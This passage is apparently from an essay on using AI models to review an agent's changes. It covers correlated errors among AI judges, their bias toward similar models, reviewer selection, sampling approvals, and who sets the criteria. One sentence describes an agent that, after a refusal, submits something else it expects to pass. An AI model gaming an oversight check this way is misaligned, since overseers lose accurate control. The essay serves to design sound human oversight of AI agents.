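Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. Both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, and they would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong. Expected agreement is therefore about 65%. If they actually agree 83% of the time, they exceed expected agreement by 18 percentage points out of a possible 35, so CAPA is 0.18/0.35, or about 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that give slightly more probability to different answers count as more alike than two that give all their probability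 to different answers.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble each other, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

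Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI reviewers may therefore become less independent just as people begin to rely on them more. However, the researchers measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

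In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. The overlap was greater for models that came from the same company, shared an underlying design, or were more accurate. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract unrelated models, or people, too. But a reviewer is just as likely to miss a mistake that tempts everyone as one that two models learned from the same source.

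For the same reason, adding reviewers helps only a little. If the errors of every two judges have a correlation of r, k judges are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a correct answer lost the vote on about 14%.

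### Choosing and checking the reviewer

A model from another family is a sensible first choice of approver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a different family check a solution often helped more than having a model check its own. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking other families. However, models from different companies can make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on one benchmark, but more independent panels didn't always have the most accurate majority votes.

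The developer can test for shared mistakes directly. She could collect fifty faults that residents or colleagues have found in the agent's past work, give them to several possible reviewers, and pick the one that catches the most. She should mix in some sound changes to count false alarms.

People should write the criteria, and do so before the agent starts. The criteria should be specific enough to check, such as "Can two people on one card each reserve a book?" A reviewer asked only "Is this page good?" has to apply its own preferences, which may be the agent's too. The layout of the criteria may still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines whether a judge's marks depend on the order in which a marking scheme lists the possible scores. The developer can cancel out any such effect by running several versions of the scheme, with each score appearing equally often in each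 position, and averaging the results.

The reviewer should also have information that the agent lacks, such as tests the agent has never seen, residents' complaints and a note from the library's staff about shared cards. Two systems with the same training can reach different conclusions if one has a relevant fact that the other lacks. Anthropic improved its check mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the place code was being sent was public. The check's miss rate on an outside company's deliberately harmful test cases then fell from 12% to 7%.

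Finally, people should investigate a random sample of what the reviewer approves. In the example, if the reviewer misses half the faulty changes and refuses no good ones, it approves 950 of the 1,000 changes, including 50 faulty ones. A sample of 60 should contain about three faulty changes. If the reviewer misses only a tenth, the sample should contain fewer than one on average.

Checking a sample of approvals won't uncover good proposals that the reviewer refused. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others against its own answers underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. A person should therefore decide every appeal against a refusal, whether from the agent or anyone affected. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Appeals won't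 uncover every wrongful refusal, though, because rather than appeal, an agent may submit something else that it expects to pass.

### Who writes the reviewer's criteria

If the developer sees only the changes that the reviewer passes, the reviewer is a gatekeeper, and whoever writes its criteria has agenda power over her. Suppose the criteria reward fast pages and don't mention screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind residents. When the reviewer rejects changes, the agent will learn to make pages faster but not to make them work with screen readers. The developer will see only changes that meet the criteria, even if blind residents can't use the pages.

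The company that sells an agent often also writes the criteria for approving its actions. Anthropic supplies the standard rules for Claude Code's automated check, and customers can add actions that the check must always refuse. The company knows more than most customers about how its agent fails. But it also benefits if the agent can work without interruption, so customers have reason to read the standard rules as well as add to them.

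When an organisation's criteria are incomplete, the decision depends on which model applies them. In Kireyev's study, GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini chose from identical sets of hotels, but GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, because the models weighed price against quality differently. An organisation that asks only for "a suitable hotel" leaves that trade-off to whoever picked the model.

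The coding agent shouldn't write its own reviewer's criteria, because they would omit anything the agent had failed to consider. For the library, staff could draft the criteria from residents' needs and the council could approve them. The developer should keep a dated copy and retest the reviewer on her fifty known faults whenever the criteria or the reviewing model changes.
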